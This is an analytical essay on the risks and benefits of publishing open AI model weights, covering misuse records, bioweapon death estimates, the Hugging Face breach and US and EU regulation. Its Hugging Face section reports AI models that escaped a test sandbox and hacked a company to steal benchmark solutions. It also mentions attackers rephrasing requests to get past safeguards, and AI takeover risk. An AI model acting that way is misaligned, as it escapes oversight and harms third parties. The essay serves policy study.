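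The compilers warn that they are counting what people reported, which isn't the same as what happened. Some of the increase must come from security companies looking harder. They grade 146 of the 289 cases as confirmed, and only 57 have two or more independent publishers. The worst gap for estimating the marginal risk of open models is that the reports name the model in only 119 cases.

A few cases clearly involve open models. Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated an attacker who used an AI agent powered by DeepSeek to run most of a campaign's attack phase. OODA Loop's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* summarises findings by the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 that Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine work to AI. DeepSeek's models were popular with these groups because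 the models perform well and users can customise them, though the researchers couldn't always tell which model a group had used.

The doubling is a comparison of before and after, not a direct measure of harm, and the groups may also have had more staff or new orders. An attack with an open model isn't necessarily a result of publishing its weights. DeepSeek also sells access to its models through its own service, so an attacker might have been able to do the same thing if the company had kept the weights private. Publication matters when an attacker needs to alter the model, hide from its developer or keep using it after the developer has cut them off.

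Closed models have a long record of misuse too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. In another, suspected members of an extortion collective broke into a software company and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

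Closed models can also help criminals, so comparing an open release with a world in which AI helps no criminals would overstate what the release adds. Kapoor and colleagues had warned against assuming that closed models are safe. In one of Anthropic's cases, the attackers used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. But Anthropic eventually saw what they were doing, stopped them, and shared what it had learned. The developer of an open model can't see or stop what someone does with a private copy.

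Open models will tend to leave fewer reports than closed models for the same amount of harm, so a higher count of known cases for closed models doesn't show that they cause more harm. Anthropic finds misuse by examining activity on its own service, while Unit 42 learned about the DeepSeek campaign because the attacker's AI agent accidentally made its own files public. Sometimes nobody outside the attack learns enough to name the model. In October 2026, The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) described another campaign, with an estimated 62 targets, that was also discovered through infrastructure the attackers had left exposed.

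Anthropic reports that the attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that it found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, which have additional safeguards. So few if any criminals had been able to use a model of that strength freely until November 2026, when Kimi K3.1 Pro made this possible.

### Greenblatt's estimate of expected deaths

Nobody has a comparable record for biological attacks, so any estimate has to rest on assumptions. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made one in 2025, in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, for models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He thinks that publishing such models would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world in which only well-guarded closed models have this ability.

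The figure is an expected value, and in the great majority of years nobody would die. It comes from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt takes to have killed about 30 million people. Greenblatt thinks open models at this level would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%".

Multiplying a chance of exactly 0.1 per cent by 30 million deaths gives 30,000, not the headline figure of 100,000. To reach 100,000, either the added chance has to be about 0.33 per cent or the average pandemic has to be worse than COVID. Greenblatt mentions that rare, extreme cases contribute much of the total, and that one attack might inspire others. The table shows how much the answer depends on these choices. Only the first row uses Greenblatt's own round numbers, and the last three vary them.

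| Assumption | Added chance per year | Average deaths | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's lower limit, with a COVID-like pandemic | 0.1% | 30 million | 30,000 |
| The chance that gives the headline figure | 0.33% | 30 million | 100,000 |
| One pandemic in ten kills a billion people | 0.1% | 127 million | 127,000 |
| A tenth of the added chance | 0.01% | 30 million | 3,000 |

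In the third row, pandemics that would happen about once in 10,000 years account for nearly four-fifths of the expected deaths. No experiment with beginners or benchmarks can test that assumption. The last row might apply if there were far fewer capable terrorists than Greenblatt assumes. Greenblatt says the estimate depends heavily on their number and considers it quite uncertain, though as far as Greenblatt knows, it is similar to what experts in the field believe.

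One commenter on the essay objected that terrorists could already do enormous damage with simple means and almost never try. This is a good reason to think there are few capable attackers, but even very few could add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a pandemic. One serious attempt every ten years would be enough if the model raised that attempt's chance of causing a pandemic by one percentage point.

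Greenblatt values each death at $1 million to $10 million, including the wider economic damage, and gets a loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that loss, publishing the model would have to raise world output by roughly 0.1 to 1 per cent beyond what people gain from buying access to it. Greenblatt doubts that it would. With the last row's 3,000 deaths, the loss would be only $3 billion to $30 billion, and the benefits of publication could more plausibly exceed it. Whether publication does more economic good than harm can therefore depend on an input that nobody has measured.

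The trial by Hong and colleagues can be used to check the added chance. Suppose, very roughly, that AI help multiplies the chance of a successful attack by about 1.4, the same factor as for success on a typical laboratory task in the trial. For AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year, the existing chance of a man-made pandemic would have to be 0.25 per cent a year, or once in 400 years. If the factor were 2.6, the top of the trial's range, an existing chance of about 0.06 per cent a year would be enough. Neither figure is absurd, but the first requires the danger without AI to be quite high already. Greenblatt's figure describes a model that helps amateurs a great deal, and there is no good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did.

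Greenblatt wasn't sure whether such a model existed either, and put the chance that o3 qualified, when used to its full ability, at perhaps 35 per cent. Multiplying this by 100,000 gives 35,000 expected deaths a year from publishing a model as capable as o3. OpenAI had placed o3 below its High level, which shows a weakness of thresholds: a model that probably falls just short of one can still carry a large expected harm, because the testers might be wrong. The trial, which came later and let participants use o3 among other models, is a reason to lower the 35 per cent considerably.

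Despite the 100,000 deaths, Greenblatt advises people who worry mainly about AI taking over from humanity not to campaign against such a release. Greenblatt puts the chance of a takeover at around 30 per cent and expects AI to kill perhaps 20 per cent of people on average across all possible outcomes. Open weights let researchers outside the companies study how to keep AI under control, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt thinks these effects probably save more lives than would be lost to the biological risk.

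This second conclusion depends almost entirely on the 20 per cent estimate. In a world of eight billion people, a 20 per cent risk means 1.6 billion expected deaths, so a release would make up for 100,000 deaths if it reduced the danger by one part in 16,000. Nobody could measure so small an effect. Greenblatt accepts that a release could instead increase the danger, for instance by helping outsiders build more capable AI. If it did so by one part in 16,000, the expected deaths from the release would double to 200,000. The effect on takeover risk could therefore easily matter more than the effect on bioterrorism, but this arithmetic can't tell us whether a release would raise or lower that risk. Another commenter pointed out that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones, which weakens the case for publishing the most dangerous models.

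Greenblatt doesn't recommend publication, calling it "a large tax in blood" in return for an uncertain benefit. Greenblatt expects open release to become harmful overall once models can speed up AI research by about half, survive and copy themselves without human help, or help design new biological weapons.

Greenblatt thinks better checks on orders for synthetic DNA could remove most of the danger at the earlier level, and that filtering virology out of the training data might cut the danger by a factor of two or three. The evidence for filtering is mixed. OpenAI filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as a similar model whose biology data had not been halved. Removing all the data on a subject may work better than removing half of it.

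### Two readings of the same record

A proactionary reader can point out that no one has shown an open model to have caused a catastrophe. The largest trial found no significant benefit to beginners, and when OpenAI tried to make its own model dangerous, the result was weaker than an existing closed model. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of the people with AI would complete the trial's central tasks, but 5 per cent did, which also supports some scepticism. Under More's triage rule, officials should spend their effort on cybercrime that is already happening.

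Most of this is correct, and it counts against the claim that open models are already making bioterrorism easy. But the forecasters also overestimated success without AI (12 per cent against the actual 6.6), so part of their mistake was about how hard laboratory work is. The reading also treats an absence of proof as reassuring, which it is only if we would expect to have seen proof by now, and for the pandemic risk we wouldn't. If open models had added a 0.33 per cent chance of a pandemic every year, it would take about 900 years without one to rule this out with 95 per cent confidence. The sixteen months since the release of gpt-oss therefore provide almost no evidence about a risk of that size.

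Cyberattacks are a difficulty for the proactionary because the harm they cause is already plentiful and is increasing. A proactionary could still argue that closed models contribute as much to this harm as open ones do, but the available reports can't show this because they over-represent models whose developers monitor how they are used.

A precautionary reader would point to the trend in capabilities and the limits of testing. In June 2026, open models got about a third of the way through a simulated attack. By November, they matched a closed model that had been at the frontier in June. Tests also can't rule out rare disasters. Anthropic has said of its own evaluations that ruling out the next level of danger "may soon be difficult or impossible". If so, it would be at least as hard for a model that anyone can change as for one that a company fully controls.

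The weakness of this argument is that "cannot rule out" covers too many dangers. Nobody can rule out that a search engine will help someone start an epidemic, and five people in the trial managed the central tasks with the internet alone. Acting on every danger that tests can't exclude brings back the paralysis objection. Rising scores aren't enough either, because the trial showed that a model can score far above experts on written tests and still help beginners little. The precautionary case is stronger when it stays within the limits set by the evidence. The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 AI models multiplied a beginner's chances of success on a typical task by much more than 2.6. An effect within that limit could still justify serious concern about a very large harm, but it doesn't support every scenario.

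The lack of a catastrophe so far is, by itself, very weak evidence about how dangerous stronger models will be. People who expect the danger to jump at some threshold and people who expect it to stay small both predict that weaker models will cause no pandemic.

The record is more informative if we know why attacks failed or never happened. Obstacles unrelated to the model, such as a shortage of people who want to cause an epidemic or the difficulty of keeping cells alive by hand, will probably remain when a better model comes out, but obstacles caused by the model's own mistakes may suddenly disappear. Hong and colleagues found both kinds. Their participants struggled with techniques that are easier to learn from video than from text, and they also received wrong DNA sequences, a kind of error that later models tend to stop making.

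Cyberattacks face fewer lasting obstacles than biological attacks, because almost all of the work is done on a computer. Improvements in a model should therefore help attackers more directly, and a period of little harm from a weaker model is less reassuring. As of early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights have been public for only about a month.

Researchers could learn more about the biological risk, without waiting for an attack, by repeating the trial with current models and many more participants. If 6.6 per cent of people succeed without AI, a standard calculation suggests that detecting a doubling of the odds with 90 per cent reliability would take roughly 900 participants, about six times as many as Hong and colleagues had. That would be expensive for a laboratory study, but it would cost far less than a loss of even $3 billion a year.

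## What withholding weights costs, and whether openness helps defenders

More and Sunstein both insist that anyone who restricts a technology must count the harm the restriction does. When a developer keeps a model's weights private, people who defend computer systems may go without a tool they need. Its users also depend on the company that runs the model and on the government that regulates the company. Two events in the summer of 2026 provide evidence about both harms.

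### The attack on Hugging Face

Over a weekend in July 2026, an AI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large share of the world's open models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the attacker used a malicious dataset to exploit two flaws in the company's data-processing software and run code on one of its machines. The attacker then collected passwords and access keys and moved into several internal computer clusters. AI agents carried out the whole campaign, in many thousands of actions.

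Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted to use AI to work out what had happened. Its staff first tried leading closed models through their commercial services. The requests included large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards, which couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked them. The staff then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers. With its help, they took hours instead of the usual days to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. None of the credentials in the log left the company.

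Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on a benchmark of hacking ability, with their refusals deliberately reduced. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in the program that supplied it with software packages and used it to get out. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions and broke in to get them.

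Hugging Face described a smaller role for GLM-5.2 than the headline of Shen's *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) suggests (Zhipu is another name for Z.ai). Hugging Face used the model to analyse the attack, and separately closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. It wrote that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready to run on their own machines before an attack.

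The closed models failed because of their safeguards. A provider can fix that without publishing any weights, by vetting defenders in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. But such programmes help only defenders who have applied before the emergency, and those defenders still have to send their data to another company.

The case is good evidence that defenders benefit from having some capable open model, but much weaker evidence for publishing each new model promptly. Hugging Face needed a model that would read attack code without refusing, and analysing a log is probably easier than planning a break-in, so an older open model might have done nearly as well. If a developer withholds its newest model, defenders can still use all the earlier open ones and lose only what the new model adds.

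The incident shows that keeping weights private doesn't make a model safe, since one of the attacking models had never left OpenAI. But because the weights were private, OpenAI could still respond by deactivating that model, encrypting it and cutting off its own researchers' access.

### What closed services reveal about attackers

Hugging Face was a defender that closed models had refused to help. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, written shortly after GLM-5.2 came out, the security researcher Joshua Saxe writes that attackers who managed to use closed models had to keep setting up fake accounts and finding ways to phrase requests so that the model would help. The provider still kept a record that could later expose their methods, goals and targets to defenders. Saxe thinks this risk had limited attackers' use of AI agents.

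Saxe argues that GLM-5.2 removed the risk because attackers can easily train it to accept any request and run it privately on eight Nvidia H200 chips. Saxe expects criminals to start selling one another access to such models, as they already do with malware and stolen passwords.

The records do matter, since Anthropic could stop the extortion and espionage groups described in the previous section only because it could see what they were doing. But the records deterred fewer attackers than Saxe's argument suggests. Anthropic was still shutting down malicious operations in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2's release, so some attackers evidently accepted the risk of using a closed model. One of Saxe's readers suggested that uptake of earlier open models was slow because the large ones are hard to run, and an attacker who rents one from a hosting company can again be monitored.

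Nobody can easily measure how many attackers have switched. A fall in reports of misuse at closed providers could mean that there are fewer attackers or that more of them have private copies.

Saxe mainly recommends getting the best models, including closed ones, to defenders and to the companies that build security products, even if attackers sometimes get them too. The article doesn't conclude that developers should stop publishing weights. Saxe was angry that a US order had just shut off Anthropic's Mythos 5, because defenders using frontier models had been fixing newly found flaws far faster than attackers exploited them. For a developer with a new model, this reasoning favours selling access widely over publishing the weights, since defenders get the model and the provider keeps records of its use. This disadvantages defenders whose data must stay on site and those whom the safeguards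 wrongly block.

### Why software and biology differ

Publishing a model helps defenders more if they can act quickly on what they learn from it. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give an encouraging precedent from software. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, but they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test.

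Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier transitions were painful. When malicious programs first spread across the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. They also say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are now at real risk from AI-assisted attacks.

Places that are slow to update their equipment can remain vulnerable even when defenders get a model early. Suppose a new model can find a certain flaw, attackers need 5 days to exploit it, and a software company needs 30 days to write a repair and get it to most users. If everyone receives the model on the same day, those users are exposed for 25 days. If the company receives it a month early, they aren't exposed at all. With the same head start, a hospital that needs a year to update its equipment would still be exposed for about eleven months.

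Early access to a model helps even less against a new disease. The first COVID-19 vaccines received emergency authorisation about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. Vaccine makers can't finish a vaccine until they know which disease it is for, so six months of early access wouldn't shorten the wait by six months. It would mainly help with general preparations, such as monitoring for outbreaks and building factories that can make several kinds of vaccine.

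Attackers and defenders also need the same ability in software but mostly different abilities in biology. In software, both need to find flaws, whether to exploit or repair them, so a model that can't find flaws helps neither. In biology, the defences that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend include screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, using AI to assess new compounds, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. A limited number of suppliers, laboratories and agencies would do this work, and a developer could give them private access to a model. Hardly any of it requires the public to have a model that can help make a pathogen.

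Withholding dangerous biological knowledge hurts defenders less than withholding software skill does, although it may hold back some vaccine and medical researchers who can't use a closed service. A developer who can remove a model's virology knowledge without weakening its programming could publish the model with only the programming skill intact. This would preserve most of the defensive value of open release while avoiding the harm that takes longest to repair.

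### The order of June 2026

The second drawback of withholding weights is that users depend on whoever controls the model. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US government about its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter required a licence before the company could provide them to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). No US government had applied export controls to an AI model in this way before. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

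In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it believed the government was reacting to a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the technique had uncovered only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. This account comes from the company that received the order. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, but the government had not published it when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* appeared.

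The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, ending a 19-day shutdown. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce". IAPP's *A view from DC* cites a Politico report that the order had unnerved executives, who warned that it could undermine a US programme to sell American AI abroad.

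If a government had issued the same order about an open model, a foreign company running that model on its own computers would have lost nothing. The strongest precautionary objection to publishing weights is that it can't be undone, but in this case that protects users.

The damage was limited, though, because customers could still use Anthropic's other models or switch to its competitors. If the government was right to worry about a narrow gap in Fable 5's safeguards, it would have had more reason to worry about an equally capable open model, whose safeguards anyone can remove. Saxe found it inconsistent that the government cut off a closely monitored closed model in the same month that a nearly comparable open one became available to everyone.

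### National AI projects and the choice of supplier

Several governments want AI systems that no foreign government or company can switch off. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks these efforts in its Sovereign AI Index. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter article by one of the index's authors, reports that the index covered 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China at launch. Most of these governments don't expect to become self-sufficient. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* summarises a June 2026 workshop where participants thought the aim was mainly to manage dependence and to get AI that suits local conditions.

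Open weights are central to these plans because few countries can afford to build a competitive model from scratch. In its August update to the index, CNAS (2026) found that most national model projects that disclose their starting point adapt foreign open models. Three-fifths of those foreign models are American, and Meta's Llama was still the most popular in mid-2026.

By then Llama was well behind the best Chinese open models. Its popularity suggests that the people running many of these projects care more about control and local adaptation than about the latest abilities. If so, they would lose little if developers kept each new frontier model private for some months, but a great deal if developers stopped publishing models altogether. In April, CNAS had recommended that the United States offer its open models to countries willing to accept weaker performance in return for local control,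 and promote only models that had passed rigorous tests for dangerous capabilities.

China's government may also restrict supply. On 16 October 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an online service, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Later that month, CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* analyzed what this could mean for AI sovereignty and described the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing approach. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a Straits Times columnist thought Beijing was making clear that it could cut off supply but wasn't doing so.

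If the draft ends up restricting published weights, foreign users will keep the Chinese models they have already downloaded but may not get the next ones. Open weights therefore protect people against losing a particular model, but much less against falling behind. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that adopting Chinese open models uncritically would only replace one dependency with another. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, adds that a company can give away a model and then sell the products around it, so that customers depend on those instead.

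Those are good reasons to want several suppliers of open models. Hedlin argues that the United States should make safer open models a national priority, because otherwise it will leave the field to China. If only the more careful developers withhold their weights, the remaining open models will come from the less careful ones.

Brooks, who warns of "digital feudalism", and Microsoft and the other companies whose July letter warns of lock-in all assume that a few closed providers will dominate. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers account for about 88 per cent of US companies' use of AI through online interfaces. Its author works for Reflection, which develops open models. The figure also leaves out companies that run downloaded models on their own machines, so it probably understates customers' choices.

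### Resilience or non-proliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the broadest argument against withholding weights. They use "non-proliferation" to mean policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as licences and bans on open models. They argue that governments can't enforce these policies for long, because many organisations already know how to build capable models and the cost keeps falling. They also argue that criminals will ignore licensing rules, so enforcement will have to become steadily harsher.

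They also think non-proliferation makes society more fragile. They warn of single points of failure, as the July letter does, and cite the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A leaked model or a cheaper training method could also defeat the whole policy at once, and governments that had relied on it would have neglected their other defences. Under non-proliferation, only the staff of a few companies would have the access needed for some kinds of safety research.

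Narayanan and Kapoor would put resilience first, which means preparing in advance so that shocks cause less harm. They divide the measures into four groups. The first protects institutions such as the free press, and the second builds up research and technical expertise in government. The third includes warning systems, reporting requirements, whistleblower protection and help for defenders who adopt AI, all of which they think would be worthwhile however AI develops. The fourth includes open model releases. They accept that measures in this group could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course.

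A change of course can affect only later releases, as with More's renewal component. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that policymakers should prefer measures that do no harm if their main assumptions prove wrong. Publishing a very capable model fails that test on their own account. Selling access to it while building up defences passes more easily, provided closed access is temporary.

Kapoor and Narayanan's later essay is more useful for judging governments than developers. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for that harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. On Anthropic's account, the June order did all three. A developer that keeps its own weights private for three months acts on anticipated harm but does neither of the other two. An argument against emergency orders therefore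 applies only weakly to voluntary delay, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

A common objection is that resilience takes too long to build, and Kapoor and Narayanan largely agree that it is difficult. Legislators have to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and schools have to improve their security, and they describe the US government as bad at this. They still prefer resilience because open models follow the closed frontier within months, and withholding weights can't give defenders much more time than that. But if hospitals need two years to prepare and an open model will match the frontier in six months, they will be unprepared for eighteen months. Delaying that model by another three months would reduce the gap to fifteen months, which helps only if the hospitals use the time to prepare.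 *Beyond the Binary* proposes both a safety test for release and investment in society's preparedness.

The other reply is that resilience could fail against the worst harms. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defences against existing bioterrorism, such as restricting access to dangerous materials, will also work when terrorists use AI. That is true for each attempt, but AI could increase the number of attempts. If screening stops 90 per cent of attempts and there are ten serious ones, one gets through. If an open model raises the number to a hundred, ten get through, and screening would have to stop 99 per cent to bring that back to one. When a single success could start a pandemic, it makes sense to limit the number of capable attackers as well as improve screening.

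*AI is Not Normal Technology* raises a broader objection, that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. If so, the history of electricity and the internet is a poor guide. This challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's economic forecasts more than their argument about misuse, which they say depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given ability. In 2025 they thought AI tools for finding software flaws would tend to favour defenders, and said that restricting the tools would be counterproductive unless that balance changed.

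### Which of these costs are permanent

Some of the harm from a short delay can't be undone. Unlike Hugging Face, which could replace its stolen credentials, a hospital can't make leaked medical records secret again. Developers can reduce such losses by giving defenders early access. The remaining loss is roughly the help that the new model would have given, over a few months, to defenders who can use only open weights. That loss may still include deaths, as Sunstein's argument implies.

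Dependence builds up more slowly, and developers' release policy affects how permanent it becomes. If they publish every model six months after finishing it, outsiders' best model will always be about six months old. If they stop publishing altogether, outsiders' best model will be five years old after five years, and by then few organisations may still have the skills or equipment to run their own, which would make the dependence harder to reverse.

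Government restrictions sometimes outlast their reasons. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once put export controls on encryption software, proposed requiring government access to private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later officials undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. This is some evidence that limits on open models could be removed, although reversing the encryption controls took years. In another of their examples, terrorism after the invention of dynamite helped expand government surveillance, and they don't suggest that anyone later reduced it.

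The most lasting harm would be the permanent tyranny that some supporters of open weights fear. The June order fell far short of that, and the government reversed it within three weeks, but it showed how easily access can be cut off. A single unpublished letter ended access to a model that hundreds of millions of people could use, and foreign customers had no part in the decision to send or withdraw it.

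## Who must prove what before weights are published

The June order was an improvised decision about two models, sent in a letter that the government hadn't published. Officials, companies and researchers have also proposed general rules. Nearly all would let a developer publish a harmless model and would stop it from publishing one that could kill millions. They differ on what a developer may do when the evidence is inconclusive, which determines who bears the burden of proof in practice.

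### American rules, from monitoring to approval

The US government's first position was that developers may publish model weights. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, issued *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a study that President Biden had ordered. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out for the future. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds for concern, and restrict access only if the evidence warranted it.

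This puts the burden of proof where More wants it, but it also makes somebody responsible for looking for the proof. Its weakness is that a restriction can affect only later models. Officials can partly avoid this by watching the best closed models, which open models tend to match some months later, but officials need to set their thresholds before that happens.

The monitoring plan soon lost its political support. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and the administration's AI Action Plan that July encouraged developers to publish open models. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which the government reviews frontier models before release if their developers agree. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the order explicitly avoids a licensing regime, an exclusion that White House adviser David Sacks had secured. Formally, a developer with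 inconclusive results could therefore still publish.

In practice the review has been less voluntary. When OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6, it limited access to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and it told officials who they were. In July the administration cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that this formalised a practice of government approval. OpenAI could widen access quickly once officials agreed. An open developer that received the same request would have to hold back the weights, with no published standard for what it must show to get permission. Senators made a similar complaint in a letter (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) and asked for a "public, durable, and technically grounded" framework in law.

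Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill, one of several drafts in Congress, that would require developers of the largest models to join a federal evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Deploying a model without complying would be illegal, and publishing its weights would count as deployment. The bill would not require the model to pass the evaluation, so a developer who handed everything over and got an inconclusive result could apparently still publish.

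*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* in the newsletter Transformer (December 2026). Neither proposal is law.

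A power to block and a requirement for approval have opposite effects when a model's safety is uncertain. If officials must find a model unsafe before they can block it, the developer can publish the weights when tests are inconclusive. If the developer needs approval, the weights stay private after the same tests unless the regulator is willing to approve a model it has doubts about. A power to block is also of little use for open weights unless developers must give notice and wait before publishing.

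Any of these rules needs a baseline, because a model is dangerous only in comparison with what people could already do. The July text of Representative Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) appears to exclude risks from information that anyone can find in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer could therefore defend a model by pointing to a textbook but not to a rival's model. This would prevent the creeping baseline described earlier, in which every release adds a little to the last one and nobody is held responsible for the total. The exclusion covers only information, though, and much of the danger in cyberattacks comes from what a model does rather than what it tells people. The sponsors have since revised the bill, and Transformer reports that the new version sets no binding federal safety standards.

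### The European exemption and where it stops

The European Union's AI Act treats ordinary general-purpose models differently from the most powerful ones, and it doesn't require anyone to show that an ordinary model is safe before its weights are published. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to the companies that build on their models. Developers of ordinary models are exempt from both duties if they publish the weights, with information about the model's architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence. They still need a policy for respecting copyright and must publish a summary of the training data.

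The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, test it against simulated attackers, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, whether or not the weights are public. A developer can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, but must substantiate the claim. The burden of proof therefore moves to the developer above a set amount of computation. Computation is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, since a smaller model with well-chosen training can outperform a larger one at a specific task.

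The EU's AI Act doesn't require approval before release. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, covers most of what developers should do when the evidence about risk is inconclusive. Developers who sign it agree to go ahead only if they have judged the systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty. A signatory who can't reach that judgement should therefore wait. But signatories make the judgement themselves, and the rule is more or less cautious depending on how large a margin they choose.

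Regulators can also act after a model's release. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. It can also ask a developer to recall a model, but no developer could recall published weights. Tse and colleagues explain that under the Act, somebody who significantly changes a model's capabilities or its systemic risk becomes a provider with duties of their own. That rule may work for a software company that adapts a model for banks, but it won't reach an anonymous user who removes a model's refusals and posts the result.

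### Amodei's call for mandatory testing

On 27 July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a position between a ban and free release in a post for the company. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning open models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. Anthropic was by then the most prominent company that hadn't signed the industry letter in favour of open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

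Amodei has two worries, and open weights matter to only one of them. He worries more that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. It could train its most dangerous model in secret, so a rule about publication wouldn't help. Amodei would keep advanced chips out of China and crack down on large-scale distillation, in which a company trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He also worries that people will misuse models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or that the models will have serious flaws. He accepts that open models may be riskier here, but thinks banning American businesses from using them would be pointless, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

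To address this second danger, Amodei wants mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He welcomes proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and the model's own behaviour. He disputes the industry letter's claim that wide access helps defenders, giving the example of a virus that attackers could make quickly from common materials but that defenders would need years to respond to. But he also wants tests to settle whether wide access helps defenders.

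Amodei writes in his post that the risk of open models "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". This assumes that testing will give an answer, and the post doesn't say what should happen if it doesn't. Anthropic's own evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't rule out that the model would help a state weapons programme. Two people could both support Amodei's proposal and still disagree about whether a developer may publish a model's weights after a result like that.

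Critics think the proposal amounts to a ban. Mike Masnick of Techdirt (2026) paraphrases Amodei as opposing a ban on open models while wanting to ban "all the conditions that make quality open weight models possible". Masnick objects mainly to the crackdown on distillation, arguing that if tests catch dangerous abilities however a model acquired them, restricting distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. This is right about misuse, but it doesn't answer Amodei's other worry, because a government that wants powerful AI for its army gains from distillation whether or not anyone tests the result.

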